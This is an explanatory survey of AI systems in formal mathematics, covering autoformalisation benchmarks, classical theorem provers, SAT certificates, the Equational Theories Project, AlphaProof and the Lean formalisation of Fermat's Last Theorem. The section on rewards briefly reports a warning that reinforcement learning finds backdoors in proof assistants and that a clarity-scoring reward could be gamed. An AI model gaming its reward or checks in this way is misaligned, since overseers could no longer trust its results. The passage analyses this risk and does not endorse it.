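The newer models translate so much better that the judge's mistakes are now the bigger problem. Suppose a judge is wrong 10% of the time, and 10 of 1,000 translations are unfaithful. It will reject 9 of those 10, but also 99 of the 990 faithful ones, so only about 8% of the translations it rejects will be unfaithful. The last two rows of the table show roughly this pattern.

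The true accuracy of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 on these statements is therefore probably above 83%. It is hard to say how far above, because only GPT-5.2 judged their translations, nobody audited the ones it accepted, and Claude Opus 5.5 helped sort the rejections of its own translations. Both models may also have seen the textbooks in training.

In more advanced mathematics, Mathlib may also lack the definitions that a statement needs. *MathAtlas* (Patel, Arias and colleagues, 2026) collected about 52,000 theorems, definitions and other items from 103 graduate textbooks. The best system tested translated 9.8% of the theorems, examples and exercises correctly, and the best result for definitions was 16.7%. For about 700 items that depend on the longest chains of earlier definitions, the figure fell to 2.6%. The models tested were openly available and much weaker than GPT-6 Astra, so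 these results are weak evidence of what the best systems can do now. But the drop on items with many prerequisites suggests that success on undergraduate textbooks may not carry over to research.

The judges often made mistakes here too. On 200 graduate-level examples with human labels, GPT-5.2 judged 86% of the definitions and 80% of the theorem statements correctly. The cheaper judge that Patel and colleagues used for their main results got 80% and 75% right.

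### People and AI tools together

In practice, a person often shares the work with a model. *Human agency in initial human-AI proof formalization workflows* (Collins, Frieder and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey and an experiment on this collaboration, both carried out before largely autonomous coding agents became popular.

The survey, from late 2025, had 31 usable responses from mathematics students and researchers. Two-thirds of those who answered the question about workflows wanted to use AI while keeping high-level control. The most common complaint was that the tools were unreliable, but many of the people who complained about this still used them.

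In the experiment, seven people who knew at least some Lean each had to formalise the statements and written proofs of six problems, three without AI tools and three with any tools they liked. Access to tools raised the probability of a fully correct result by 0.30 (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.50). It had no statistically significant effect on the time taken, but the confidence interval was wide enough to include a saving or a loss of more than half an hour per problem.

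Five of the seven participants did most of the formalising themselves and used AI to complete lines or find theorems in the library. One participant found machine translations of statements useful even when they were wrong, because they pointed to definitions the participant had not considered. Another, who had little experience of Lean or mathematics, left nearly everything to AI and solved only one problem.

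Seven participants and 42 attempts are too few to show which way of working is best. The result also combines statements with proofs, so it doesn't show whether the tools made the statements themselves more faithful.

### The unit distance counterexample

How many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly 1 apart? A row of points spaced 1 apart gives n − 1 such pairs, and a square grid with the same spacing gives nearly 2n. In 1946 Erdős conjectured that the maximum cannot grow much faster than n. More exactly, he proposed the upper bound n^(1 + C/log log n) for some constant C, where C/log log n shrinks towards 0 as n grows.

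In May 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its models had found a counterexample to the unit distance conjecture. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* called it the first AI proof that would probably have been published in a top mathematics journal if people had produced it alone. Several mathematicians had checked the argument, and Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026) published a shorter version that they had verified themselves in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*.

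About a week later, the company Logical Intelligence released a 33,087-line Lean version written by its AI system Aleph Prover. The company's *Aleph Prover Formalized Planar Unit Problem Disprove* (2026) explains that the proof assumed two theorems of number theory that Mathlib did not contain. People therefore had to check the Lean statements of both assumptions as well as that of the counterexample. A mistake in an assumption is at least as dangerous as one in the conclusion, because Lean does not require a proof of an assumption, and a false assumption can make anything provable.

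After Aleph Prover's first attempt, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, one of the outside reviewers, found errors in the statements of the assumed theorems. Lean could not have detected these errors, which Aleph Prover corrected in a second attempt.

In the Xena Project's *Human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled* (2026), Buzzard wrote that he and his colleague Thomas Browning had looked at the work and concluded that the company had done what it claimed. It had formalised a proof that if a deep theorem of number theory holds, then the counterexample exists. (Buzzard mentions one theorem, while the company lists two.) He called the missing theorem the "elephant in the room" because its proof takes more than 100 pages.

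A month later Boris Alexeev of OpenAI announced a Lean proof that made no such assumptions. The company's model Sol had written it under his direction. The proof was 1.2 million lines long, over half the size of Mathlib. Buzzard ran it on his own computer and confirmed that it proved hard theorems of number theory.

The Erdős unit-distance conjecture has more than one version, so its name alone doesn't identify what was disproved. The Lean project *The uniform-constant Erdős unit-distance conjecture is false* formalises a separate one-page disproof, which shows that for every C, some arrangements of n points have more than Erdős's bound of n^(1 + C/log log n) pairs at distance 1. In a weaker version, the number of such pairs eventually stays below n^(1 + ε) for any fixed ε > 0. The one-page result does not refute that version, because C/log log n eventually drops below any fixed ε.

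Checking a statement can be quick even when the mathematics is difficult. In July 2026 a mathematician sent Buzzard an AI-generated counterexample to a 60-year-old question of Alexander Grothendieck's. Buzzard refused to read the 12-page prose version, asked for a Lean version, and received a 1,076-line file four hours later. After scanning it for malicious code, he needed less than five minutes to confirm that the statement used only concepts from Mathlib, that it claimed the right counterexample, and that the proof compiled. If the file had introduced its own definition of a central concept, he would have had to check that too.

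## Searching for proofs with logical rules

Once a claim has a faithful formal statement, the next step is to find a proof. Programs called *automated theorem provers* were doing this decades before language models could. They add a new statement only when a rule of inference permits it, so every step is valid unless the program has a bug. But most of the statements they derive are irrelevant to the claim they are trying to prove.

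### Assuming the opposite

Most of these provers work by *refutation*. The program adds the negation of the goal to the axioms and derives consequences until it reaches a contradiction. Because the rules are sound, the contradiction shows that the axioms and the negated goal can't all be true together, so the goal follows from the axioms.

Provers usually work with *clauses*, which are basic claims or their negations joined by "or". The *resolution* rule derives "C or D" from "C or L" and "D or not L". For equations, a more efficient rule called *superposition* uses an equation to replace part of another statement, after filling in variables so that one side of the equation matches that part. Kondylidou, Blanchette and Heule illustrate it in *Tao's Equational Proof Challenge Accepted* (2026) with the equation f(f(x)) = g(x). Replacing the inner two f's in f(f(f(x))) gives f(g(x)), and replacing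 the outer two gives g(f(x)), so these must be equal.

Proving that xy = yx in any group where xx = e for every x takes only a few such steps. The prover negates the goal by assuming that two elements, which it names a and b, do not commute.

```
 1. (xy)z = x(yz)      axiom
 2. ex = x             axiom
 3. xx = e             axiom
 4. ab ≠ ba            negated goal
 5. x(xz) = z          from 1, 2 and 3
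 6. x(y(xy)) = e       from 1 and 3
 7. xe = x             from 3 and 5
 8. y(xy) = x          from 5, 6 and 7
 9. xy = yx            from 5 and 8
10. ab ≠ ab            from 4 and 9
```

Line 5 comes from rewriting (xx)z in two ways. Line 1 turns it into x(xz), while lines 3 and 2 turn it into z. Line 6 comes from (xy)(xy) in the same way. Substituting x for z in line 5 gives x(xx) = x, which is line 7 because xx is e.

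Line 8 comes from substituting y(xy) for z in line 5. The left side becomes x(x(y(xy))), which line 6 reduces to xe and line 7 then reduces to x. The right side is y(xy). Line 9 comes from substituting y for x and xy for z in line 5, which gives y(y(xy)) = xy. Line 8 reduces the left side to yx. In line 10, something differs from itself, which is a contradiction, so the search is over.

Only line 10 uses the negated goal, so deleting lines 4 and 10 leaves a direct proof. This proof is close to the usual one, since it amounts to multiplying line 6 by x and then line 8 by y. The prover found these steps by trying every overlap between equations, without planning to multiply by anything.

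### Keeping the search small

The ten lines leave out everything the prover derived but didn't need. In the full procedure, called *saturation*, the prover picks a clause, combines it in every permitted way with the clauses it has already picked, adds the results to a waiting list and picks again. If every ordered pair of clauses produced one new clause, 10 clauses would become 110 after one round, 12,210 after two and about 149 million after three.

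An ordering of expressions prevents much of this growth. The prover uses an equation only to replace a larger expression with a smaller one, so it uses line 5 to turn x(xz) into z but never z into x(xz). Otherwise, it could keep expanding z forever. It uses line 1 only to move brackets to the right. Neither side of line 9 is simpler than the other, so provers apply it only where it puts letters into a fixed order, for example by turning ba into ab.

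The prover also uses new clauses to simplify old ones. Once it has line 8, it can replace y(xy) with x in line 6, which then becomes xx = e. This is the same as line 3, so the prover deletes line 6.

With these savings, the prover can still prove all the same theorems, and it can sometimes stop. For example, with the plain group axioms and a suitable ordering, saturation ends with ten equations from which nothing new follows. This shows that xy = yx does not follow from the axioms.

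Many provers also discard any clause above a certain length. This often helps a great deal, but it can remove clauses that a proof needs, so if the search runs out of clauses without finding a proof, one may still exist.

### The Robbins problem

In 1933 Edward Huntington published axioms for Boolean algebra, the algebra of "and", "or" and "not". Herbert Robbins changed one of them and asked whether the new axioms still described the same algebra. In his version, with + for "or" and n for "not", + is commutative and associative, and n(n(x + y) + n(x + n(y))) = x. Alfred Tarski was among those who failed to find the answer, according to *Solution of the Robbins Problem* in TPTP, a library of test problems for theorem provers.

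In October 1996, William McCune announced in *Robbins Algebras Are Boolean* that EQP, a prover developed at Argonne National Laboratory, had proved that all Robbins algebras are Boolean. The successful search took about a week of computer time.

EQP's search built on a result by Steve Winker. As McCune notes in *Robbins Algebra Lemmas* (1996), Winker had shown in the early 1980s that it was enough to find two elements C and D with n(C + D) = n(C). EQP could therefore assume that n(x + y) ≠ n(x) for all x and y, and look for a contradiction. It also treated sums that differ only in order or brackets as the same, which avoided the trouble with equations like line 9.

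McCune later published simpler proofs, and Grabowski (2001), in *Robbins Algebras vs. Boolean Algebras*, gave a version checked by the proof assistant Mizar.

### SAT solvers and certificates

Some mathematical questions come down to a finite list of true-or-false variables. A *SAT solver* determines whether these variables can be given values that satisfy a set of constraints. It guesses a value for one variable and fills in any values that this forces. If this leads to a conflict, the solver identifies the guesses responsible, adds a constraint that forbids that combination, and goes back to try another. Researchers have used SAT solvers to prove theorems about voting.

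If the constraints can be satisfied, the solver prints the values and anyone can check them. A negative answer is harder to trust because it covers every possible combination. The solver therefore also writes a *certificate*, a list of the clauses it added, which a second program can check. Take these four constraints:

```
1. p or q
2. p or not q
3. not p or q
4. not p or not q
```

The certificate needs only two lines. The first is "p", which can be checked by assuming that p is false. Constraint 1 then forces q to be true and constraint 2 forces q to be false, so p must be true. The second line is the contradiction, which follows because constraints 3 and 4 force opposite values of q when p is true.

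DRAT is a standard format for such certificates. It also lets the solver delete clauses it no longer needs, and add some clauses that don't follow from the others, as long as they can't make a solvable problem unsolvable. LRAT adds the numbers of the clauses that justify each step, such as 1 and 2 for "p" above. An LRAT checker doesn't have to search for the justification, so it can be simple enough for people to prove it correct.

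The best-known use of such a certificate concerns Pythagorean triples, which are sets of three whole numbers with a² + b² = c², such as 3, 4 and 5. The problem is whether one can colour every whole number red or blue so that no triple has a single colour. Each number has one variable, "this number is red", and each triple has two constraints. For 3, 4 and 5, the constraints are that at least one of the three is red and at least one is not.

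A suitable colouring exists for the numbers up to 7,824, but not for those up to 7,825. There are more than 10²³⁵⁵ ways to colour 7,825 numbers, so no computer could try them one by one. *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer* (Heule, Kullmann and Marek, 2016) used one kind of solver to split the problem into many smaller cases and another to solve each case. This took about two days on 800 processor cores.

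The DRAT certificate filled almost 200 terabytes. Heule and colleagues checked it and published a 68-gigabyte compressed version from which anyone can rebuild it.

*Efficient Certified Resolution Proof Checking* (2016) later repeated the check with a formally verified program, using a new proof from another solver rather than the original one. The paper reports that solving took 508 days of processor time, converting the proof into a more detailed format took 871, and checking one million cases took 2,608. The detailed proof filled 389 terabytes. A separate 12-minute check confirmed that the million cases covered every possibility.

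Checking therefore took about five times as long as solving. People still had to confirm that the constraints express the question about triples. This is the faithfulness problem again, but it is fairly mild here because two short constraints per triple are easy to understand.

### The Equational Theories Project

The Robbins problem and the colouring problem were single questions that mathematicians already cared about. In September 2024 Terence Tao launched the Equational Theories Project to answer 22 million smaller ones together. In his slides for *The Equational Theories Project* (2025), he compares such work to "population surveys" rather than "case studies".

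The questions are about *magmas*. A magma is a set with an operation ◇ that combines any two elements into an element of the same set. The operation needn't satisfy any axioms. A *law* is an equation required to hold for all elements, such as x ◇ y = y ◇ x. Not counting duplicates, such as laws that differ only in the names of their variables, there are 4,694 laws that use ◇ at most four times. The project's goal was to determine, for each ordered pair of different laws, whether every magma that satisfies the first also satisfies the second. That makes 4,694 × 4,693 = 22,028,942 questions.

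Some proofs are easy. Suppose a magma satisfies y ◇ ((z ◇ w) ◇ (y ◇ x)) = x. Every element x is then a product, so z ◇ w can be any element v, which gives y ◇ (v ◇ (y ◇ x)) = x. The prover Vampire found this by superposing the law on itself.

An implication between two laws is false if some magma satisfies the first law but not the second. Tao (2026), in *Mathematics Distillation Challenge*, asks whether x ◇ (y ◇ z) = (z ◇ w) ◇ w implies x ◇ (y ◇ x) = (x ◇ y) ◇ z. A magma on the numbers 0 to 4 shows that it does not. In this magma, 1 ◇ 2 = 3, 3 ◇ 1 = 4 and every other product is 0. Both sides of the first law are then always 0, but the second law fails because (1 ◇ 2) ◇ 1 is 4 and 1 ◇ (2 ◇ 1) is 0.

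The project answered its last question on 14 April 2025, as Bolan, Breitner and colleagues (2025) report in *The Equational Theories Project*. Their totals, which also count the 4,694 trivial cases of a law implying itself, are:

| Answer | Implications | Results written out in Lean |
|---|---|---|
| True | 8,178,279 | 10,657 |
| False | 13,855,357 | 586,925 |

Only 0.13% of the true implications needed direct proofs, because the rest followed from these by two rules. The first is transitivity: if A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C. The second is that reversing the order of every product in a result gives its mirror image, which is also true.

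False implications can be deduced in a similar way. If A implies B but does not imply C, then B can't imply C either. A single magma also refutes every implication from a law it satisfies to a law it violates, so it can settle many questions at once.

The laws include 1,496 that are equivalent because they hold only in magmas with a single element. For example, if a law has x alone on one side and no x on the other, changing x can't change the other side, so all elements must be equal.

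Provers can contain bugs, so the participants wrote scripts that rebuilt each prover's steps as a Lean proof. Compiling 22 million theorems would have taken far too long, so programs outside Lean apply transitivity and reversal. Lean has checked all the results that these programs combine, but anyone who relies on the complete table also relies on the programs.

### Where people were needed

Most of the true implications were easy for provers. Bolan and colleagues report that Prover9, an older program, can prove all the consequences of almost any one of these laws within a second.

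Longer laws are much harder, and the prover's settings then matter a great deal. In a side project on laws with eight operations, Prover9 took several hours to derive one property, but only 0.2 seconds with better limits on the length and number of clauses. However, good settings are much easier to find once a first proof exists.

Small multiplication tables or simple formulas such as x ◇ y = ax + by disproved most of the false implications. For about two dozen others, people had to design a special construction for each. The hardest proof, that law 1729 does not imply law 817, took several months and just over 4,000 lines of Lean.

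Provers still helped people look for counterexamples. Assuming that a counterexample had some extra property could make it easier to find, but the property might force the second law to hold. The participants could add the property to the first law and have a prover try to derive the second. If a long search found no proof, the property was probably safe to assume.

The project made less use of language models. ChatGPT once guessed a set of rewriting rules that settled every question about what one law implies, and models also helped write code. But on most of the hard cases, they offered nothing useful that people hadn't already thought of. The models dated from 2024 and early 2025, so the project is weak evidence of what current ones could contribute.

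One implication, together with its mirror image, is still open in a variant of the project restricted to finite magmas. No one yet knows whether every finite magma that satisfies x = y ◇ (x ◇ ((y ◇ x) ◇ y)) also satisfies x = ((x ◇ x) ◇ x) ◇ x. An infinite counterexample exists, and the participants suspect that a finite one does too.

Participants sometimes had what looked like a proof that there is no finite counterexample. Some had left out a "for all" that they meant to apply to only one half of the formula. Prover9 applies a missing "for all" to the whole formula, so it proved a different statement from the one they intended.

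### Distilling the results

Few people would learn much from a table of 22 million answers, so in March 2026 Tao and Damek Davis launched a competition to condense the table into a short, readable "cheat sheet". The SAIR Foundation, where Tao is a board member, hosted the competition.

In the first stage, contestants wrote a sheet of at most 10 kilobytes to help cheap language models answer true-or-false problems. Without help, these models were right about half the time, no better than guessing, and a prompt could raise this to 55–60%. Contestants could practise on 1,200 public problems, 200 of them chosen to resist the obvious methods. Entries closed on 20 April, and the organisers tested them on private problems.

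Several sheets worked reasonably well, but progress was limited. One entrant worked mainly with a set of 400 problems, 195 true and 205 false, described in *Less Is More* (2026). After trying more than 40 prompts on three models over five weeks, the entrant reported what the paper calls a "single-prompt ceiling".

A model can predict the answers accurately without a guide that people can read. Bolan and colleagues had already trained a small neural network on 60% of the answers, and it predicted unseen ones with 99.7% accuracy. Trained on only 0.1% of them, it was still right 92.2% of the time. But even at 99.7% accuracy, it would get about 66,000 of the 22 million answers wrong, and it gives no reasons for its answers.

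The second stage of SAIR Foundation's *Mathematics Distillation Challenge* required each answer to include a Lean proof of the implication or a Lean-checked counterexample, with no partial credit. Contestants submitted a Python program of up to 500 kilobytes, which could call a language model. One track allowed an hour per problem. In the other, a program had a fixed total time for many problems, about five minutes each on the default setting, and had to choose which ones to abandon.

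*Rózsa* (Kissas, 2026) describes an entry that solved 199 of the 200 problems in the main evaluation and finished sixth overall. Like the older provers, it derives new equations from overlaps and searches for small multiplication tables. In further tests, it had limited success when the only counterexamples were infinite.

By this stage the competition had moved some way from Tao's original idea. *A Certificate-Producing Cascade for Equational Implication* (2026), the paper on another entry, describes its distilled result as a program rather than a sheet in natural language. Rózsa's code is about 175 kilobytes, more than 17 times the limit for a cheat sheet.

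If the first law implies x ◇ y = x, then every expression equals its leftmost variable, so any equation whose two sides begin with the same variable must hold. Rózsa checks those two variables first. If they match, it tries to prove x ◇ y = x instead of the more complicated equation it was given.

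## Searching for proofs with language models

Provers such as Prover9 and Vampire work well on short equations, but most of mathematics involves far too many possible steps for them to search. A language model can narrow the search by suggesting steps like those in similar proofs. Its suggestions may be wrong, so current systems check them with a proof assistant, usually Lean.

### How a model and Lean work together

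Few people write Lean proofs out in full. They use *tactics*, commands that each build a piece of the formal proof automatically and often hide how they did it. De Moura (2026), in *Lean*, a talk about AI and mathematics, uses tactics to prove that the square of an odd number is odd. A similar proof looks like this:

```
theorem odd_square (n : ℕ) (h : ∃ k, n = 2 * k + 1) :
    ∃ m, n * n = 2 * m + 1 := by
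  obtain ⟨k, hk⟩ := h
  subst hk
  exists 2 * k * k + 2 * k
  ring
```

The hypothesis h means that n is odd, so n = 2k + 1 for some k. The tactic `obtain` names that k, and `subst` replaces n with 2k + 1. The remaining goal is to find a number m with (2k + 1)² = 2m + 1. Then `exists` supplies m = 2k² + 2k, and `ring`, a tactic for algebra, confirms that both sides equal 4k² + 4k + 1.

A model can write such a proof one tactic at a time:

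1. The model receives the current goal from Lean.
2. It writes several candidate tactics.
3. Lean runs each one and returns either the goals that remain or an error message.
4. A search program chooses which of the resulting goals to try next.
5. Once no goals remain, Lean's kernel checks the complete proof.
6. The developers train the model on the accepted proof, which makes similar tactics more likely next time.

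Suppose the model suggests m = 2k² instead. Lean accepts this, because any number is a legal suggestion. But the remaining goal is then 4k² + 4k + 1 = 4k² + 1, which is false unless k = 0, so no tactic can prove it. Lean rejects invalid steps immediately but doesn't detect dead ends, so a prover also needs a way to estimate which goals are worth pursuing.

The model must also find the right lemmas. According to *Lecture 6 — Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean*, Mathlib had about 283,000 theorems in July 2026, and a proof usually needs only a few of them. Many provers therefore include a tool that searches the library.

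### AlphaProof

*Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta et al., 2025) describes in detail how Google DeepMind built AlphaProof. For each goal, its neural network suggests tactics and estimates how much work remains. The search uses these estimates to spend more time on promising goals. Only one of the tactics suggested for a goal has to work, but if that tactic splits the goal into several parts, AlphaProof has to prove them all.

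The network has 3 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. It first learned to predict about 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of code and mathematics. It then learned from about 300,000 examples that paired a goal from Mathlib with the tactic a person used on it.

The main stage was *reinforcement learning*, in which a system attempts problems and training adjusts it according to the results. This needed far more formal problems than people had written, so a language model translated about 1 million problems from ordinary language into some 80 million Lean statements. AlphaProof could practise even on inaccurate translations, as long as they were well-formed, by trying to prove or disprove them. This stage took about 80,000 TPU-days, equivalent to running 4,000 of Google's AI chips for 20 days.

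AlphaProof lost one point for each tactic it used, so a proof with five tactics scored −5. When a goal split into parts, only the longest branch counted. If the parts took three and seven tactics, the score from that point was −7 rather than −10.

For the hardest problems, AlphaProof generated variants, such as special cases or generalisations, and trained further on those before answering. On past olympiad and Putnam problems, extending the ordinary search from 2 minutes to 12 hours on one chip raised the share solved by over 10 percentage points. Training on variants added another 15 points, but could take hundreds of TPU-days per problem.

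AlphaProof solved three of the five non-geometry problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, including one that only 5 of the 609 human contestants solved. Together with a separate geometry program, it reached a silver medallist's score, although it needed days of computation.

General-purpose language models have since overtaken AlphaProof. In *h1*, Moalla, Rammal and colleagues (2026) tested them on 100 formal research problems with known solutions, of which AlphaProof had solved 50. The inexpensive model DeepSeek V4 Flash also solved 50, with a spending limit of less than about $0.30 per problem. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 78.

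AlphaProof remains a tool that other systems can use. Google DeepMind announced one such system, AlphaProof Nexus, in May 2026, along with proofs for nine of Erdős's problems. In AlphaProof Nexus, Gemini models write the outline of a proof and can call AlphaProof to fill in individual gaps.

### Steps, whole proofs and sketches

A small network can do well when it searches one tactic at a time, because Lean rejects invalid tactics at every step. But long arguments need a plan, and a list of tactics for the current goal doesn't contain one.

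Other systems write a whole proof, compile it and give Lean's error messages back to the model for another try. Writing the whole proof lets the model plan the entire argument and use what it has learned from ordinary mathematical writing. Repairing proofs with the error messages raised the score of Goedel-Prover-V2, a 2025 model, from 88.1% to 90.4% on a collection of school competition problems.

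In h1, a model edits a Lean file, compiles it after every edit, and submits it when it seems finished. If a separate checking program rejects the file, the model writes a summary of what worked and what failed, then continues from there. Successful runs took up to 95 hours.

A third approach starts with a sketch. The model writes an informal proof, turns its main steps into formal lemmas, and marks each missing proof with `sorry`, which Lean accepts as a placeholder. Lean can then confirm that the lemmas imply the theorem before anyone has proved them, and several agents (models that can use tools and act over many steps) can work on different lemmas. But the sketch helps very little if a lemma is false or as hard to prove as the original theorem.

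Moalla and colleagues argue that such elaborate arrangements are often unnecessary. h1 solved 598 of 672 Putnam problems with DeepSeek V4 Flash, using one attempt per problem at a cost of about $1.08 each. Goedel-Architect, which assigns lemmas to separate agents, solved 597 with the same model, but it started from informal proofs, needed up to four attempts per problem and cost about $1.47 each.

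They also report that GPT-5.2 in h1 cost $81.52 to run on a problem for which the developers of another system, Numina, had budgeted $1,000 and designed a special procedure. That comparison is much less informative, because Numina relied mainly on a different model and may not have spent its full budget.

*LEVER* (2026) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. It splits problems into subgoals and considers cost when choosing what to work on. With a limit of $3 per problem, it solved 96.3% of 80 test problems, compared with 80.0% for the agent then leading the PutnamBench leaderboard. Both used the same model, and LEVER cost 34% less.

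These results are compatible if the weaker systems in both tests did worse because they were inefficient. The agent that lost to LEVER kept the full problem in its context at every turn and read 42 million tokens per problem. Moalla and colleagues found that even among simple loops, the Lean tools greatly affected cost and success. Both teams compared their own system with other people's, so an independent test would be more convincing.

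### Scores and costs in late 2026

PutnamBench contains 672 problems from the Putnam competition for undergraduates. The first four results in this table come from a January 2026 leaderboard in *A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving* (2026), and Moalla and colleagues reported the last two in October.

| System | Solved | Effort per problem |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | 47 | 1,024 attempts |
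| Goedel-Prover-V2 | 86 | 184 attempts |
| Seed-Prover 1.5 | 581 | 10 days on an H20 chip |
| Aleph Prover | 668 | $68 on average |
| h1 with DeepSeek V4 Flash | 598 | $1.08 on average |
| h1 with GPT-5.5 | 670 | less than Aleph Prover |

A system's success rate depends heavily on how many attempts it gets. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and the attempts are independent, 184 attempts give an 84% chance of solving the problem. What counts as an attempt also varies widely between systems. One attempt by Goedel-Architect allows 16 revisions of its plan, whereas one by a simpler system allows 50 rounds of work. Comparing systems by dollars spent is fairer, although prices change.

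PutnamBench can no longer separate the best systems, since 670 is the total number of solvable problems by Moalla and colleagues' count. Models may also have seen informal solutions to its problems in training, which is less likely with newer problems. On the 2025 Putnam competition, Seed-Prover 1.5 solved 11 of 12 problems, while AxiomProver and Numina solved all 12, according to *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026). AxiomProver had solved 8 during the competition itself. GPT-5.6 Sol in h1 solved all six problems of the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad.

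GPT-5.6 Sol solved 90 of 100 algebra problems at or above the level of a doctoral qualifying exam, but proved only 14 of 23 theorems in another collection at that level.

Moalla and colleagues also tested h1 on 236 statements that Formal Conjectures listed as open, and it settled eight. One was that a certain sequence of whole numbers satisfies a(n) = 4a(n−1) − a(n−3) + a(n−4) from n = 4 onwards. Other apparent successes came from mistakes in the formal statements. For example, h1 disproved the formal version of the Poincaré conjecture, a theorem in topology, because that version lacked a condition.

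In June 2026 the Lean Focused Research Organization (Lean FRO), the non-profit that develops Lean, launched a public leaderboard for harder problems, the *Lean AI formalization leaderboard*. Most of its problems are theorems with known informal proofs that public models could not solve at launch. Anyone can submit a solution, and a program checks it. The ranking is a little unfair to Aristotle, a prover from the company Harmonic, because the organisers typically dropped any problem that Aristotle could solve in a single query.

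The leaderboard also includes Fermat's Last Theorem, which is stated in one line (Lean FRO, *Fermat's Last Theorem*). Much easier proofs are now cheap. In *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (2026), agents proved every theorem in a collection about software, at a median of three minutes and about a dollar each.

### Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days

Some theorems need so much groundwork that agents have to build their own library. In *LeanMarathon* (2026), agents formalised seven theorems from two research papers on Erdős problems in about 27,000 lines of code. Formalising Fermat's Last Theorem took several hundred times as many lines.

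Anthropic's first-hand account, *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, gives the length of Claude's Lean proof as about 13 million lines. He (2026), in *Calabi-Yau at 50*, gives some 14 million. Claude's own figure of 13.5 million, which Anthropic's account also quotes, may explain the difference. Without automatically generated boilerplate, the proof is about 10.5 million lines long.

Claude followed a published exposition of the argument that Andrew Wiles and Richard Taylor completed in the 1990s, so it didn't have to discover a proof. But Mathlib lacked much of the number theory involved, so the agents had to write it.

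According to Anthropic, the first attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. The team then switched to Prove2Me, a platform that Tianyi Peng's group at Columbia University had developed with collaborators. The group's laboratory, DAPLab (2026), describes the platform's central idea as a single tree of mathematical statements linked by Lean proofs.

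Each item in the tree was one theorem. An agent could prove it by assuming the statements below it, even if those were still unproved. Dozens of agents could therefore work in parallel, some near the top of the argument and others on its foundations. Every statement also had a plain-language description, which helped agents find and reuse it.

If an agent adds a false statement, other agents may build on it and then search forever for a proof. So agents usually reviewed a statement before anyone tried to prove it.

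The agents sometimes missed mistakes. On the last evening, one objected to a lemma that another had approved. The lemma claimed that two maps are equal if they give the same results after multiplication by a number r. The same reasoning fails on a 12-hour clock, where doubling 1 and doubling 7 both give 2.

The run started on August 7, and agents closed the last gap on August 17, having proved the 29,511 theorems that the final result uses, or about one every 32 seconds. The agents' forecasts were too cautious. On the morning of the fifth day, they planned to spend another one to three weeks proving a major theorem by Barry Mazur, but they finished that evening.

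People wrote the one-line statement of the final theorem but no other Lean code and no mathematics. They did set some priorities, with messages such as "push [the] Mazur [theorem] to be done soon".

Anthropic hasn't given a cost in dollars. The agents produced about six billion tokens of output with an internal model roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1. Each $10 charged per million output tokens would add $60,000 to the bill, and the text the agents read would cost extra.

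Smaller projects can be much cheaper. In three days, Anthropic's researchers used three personal subscriptions to formalise Vinogradov's theorem, that every large enough odd number is a sum of three primes.

Kevin Buzzard, who has led a human effort to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem since 2024, congratulated Anthropic in Xena's *FLT*. He pointed out that Claude had followed the 1990s proof, while his project follows a more modern one. His team is also writing general results that others can reuse, whereas Claude proved the major theorems only in the special cases it needed.

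### Why the reward doesn't produce clear proofs

Lean accepts or rejects a proof regardless of whether a person can follow it. Lean FRO says its leaderboard doesn't measure whether code is readable or reusable, so a correct proof of ten lines counts the same as one of ten thousand.

AlphaProof's reward favoured short proofs, but it counted tactics rather than anything a reader would care about. De Moura gives an example in which one call to `grind`, a powerful tactic, replaces 40 lines. If each line were one tactic, the score would improve from −40 to −1, but a reader would see only the word `grind`. The reward also counted only the longest branch, so a proof could repeat the same argument in several shorter branches without lowering its score.

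A proof that only has to be accepted can be hard to read, as the Fermat proof shows. About two weeks after the run, Anthropic asked Claude to compare the proof with Buzzard's project, and Claude answered that the proof was not readable as mathematics. The published files have no comments, and the names of helper results are machine-generated.

The proof is also very repetitive. Claude estimates that about two in five theorem statements in the proof files repeat one from another file word for word, and that one basic lemma appears in more than 300 files. The agents proved each theorem separately, so copying a lemma was often easier than finding a shared place for it. Claude also wrote the proof, but anyone can check its figures against the published files.

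Developers could add a reward for clarity, but they would need a way to measure it. De Moura quotes Terence Tao's warning that reinforcement learning is very good at finding backdoors in proof assistants. A model that scores clarity would probably be much easier to fool than Lean's kernel, so training could produce proofs that score well for clarity but don't help people.

Some incentives still favor shorter proofs. De Moura argues that compact proofs make better training data and that stronger tactics leave less to search. Some systems, such as *LEVER*, look for better proofs during the search, and others shorten a proof after finding it.

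### Deciding what is worth proving

A program can derive new theorems forever without producing anything useful. If A and B are theorems, then so are "A and B", "A and A and B" and so on. A program that isn't trying to prove a particular statement therefore needs a way to choose which theorems to derive.

The choice is easier when there is a target, because a lemma is useful if it helps to prove something else. De Moura asked Claude Code to prove in Lean that there are infinitely many primes, without using Mathlib. Claude defined the factorial n! = 1 × 2 × … × n, which doesn't appear in the problem, and proved basic facts about it. Any prime that divides n! + 1 must be larger than n, since otherwise it would also divide n! and therefore 1.

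Judging a lemma is harder before the proof is complete. A sketch with one gap may be worse than a sketch with five if the one gap is as hard as the whole theorem. *OEIS Open* describes how AlphaProof Nexus uses language models to rank unfinished sketches by plausibility, clarity and novelty. The system converts the rankings into Elo scores, like those of chess players, and uses them when choosing which sketch to develop next. Clarity is used only to guide the search, and only language models assess it.

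Programs without a target have used simpler measures. In the 1980s, Siemion Fajtlowicz's program Graffiti began producing conjectures about graphs, which are networks of points and lines. It kept a proposed inequality only if it held for every graph in the program's collection and gave a better bound than all earlier conjectures for at least one of those graphs.

Suppose the program applied a similar rule to whole numbers and had already conjectured that n² ≥ n for every positive n. It would discard n² ≥ n − 1, which never gives a better bound, and keep n² ≥ 2n − 1, which gives a lower bound of 5 rather than 3 when n = 3. Two of the eight open statements that h1 settled came from *Written on the Wall II*, a list of conjectures from a successor to Graffiti.

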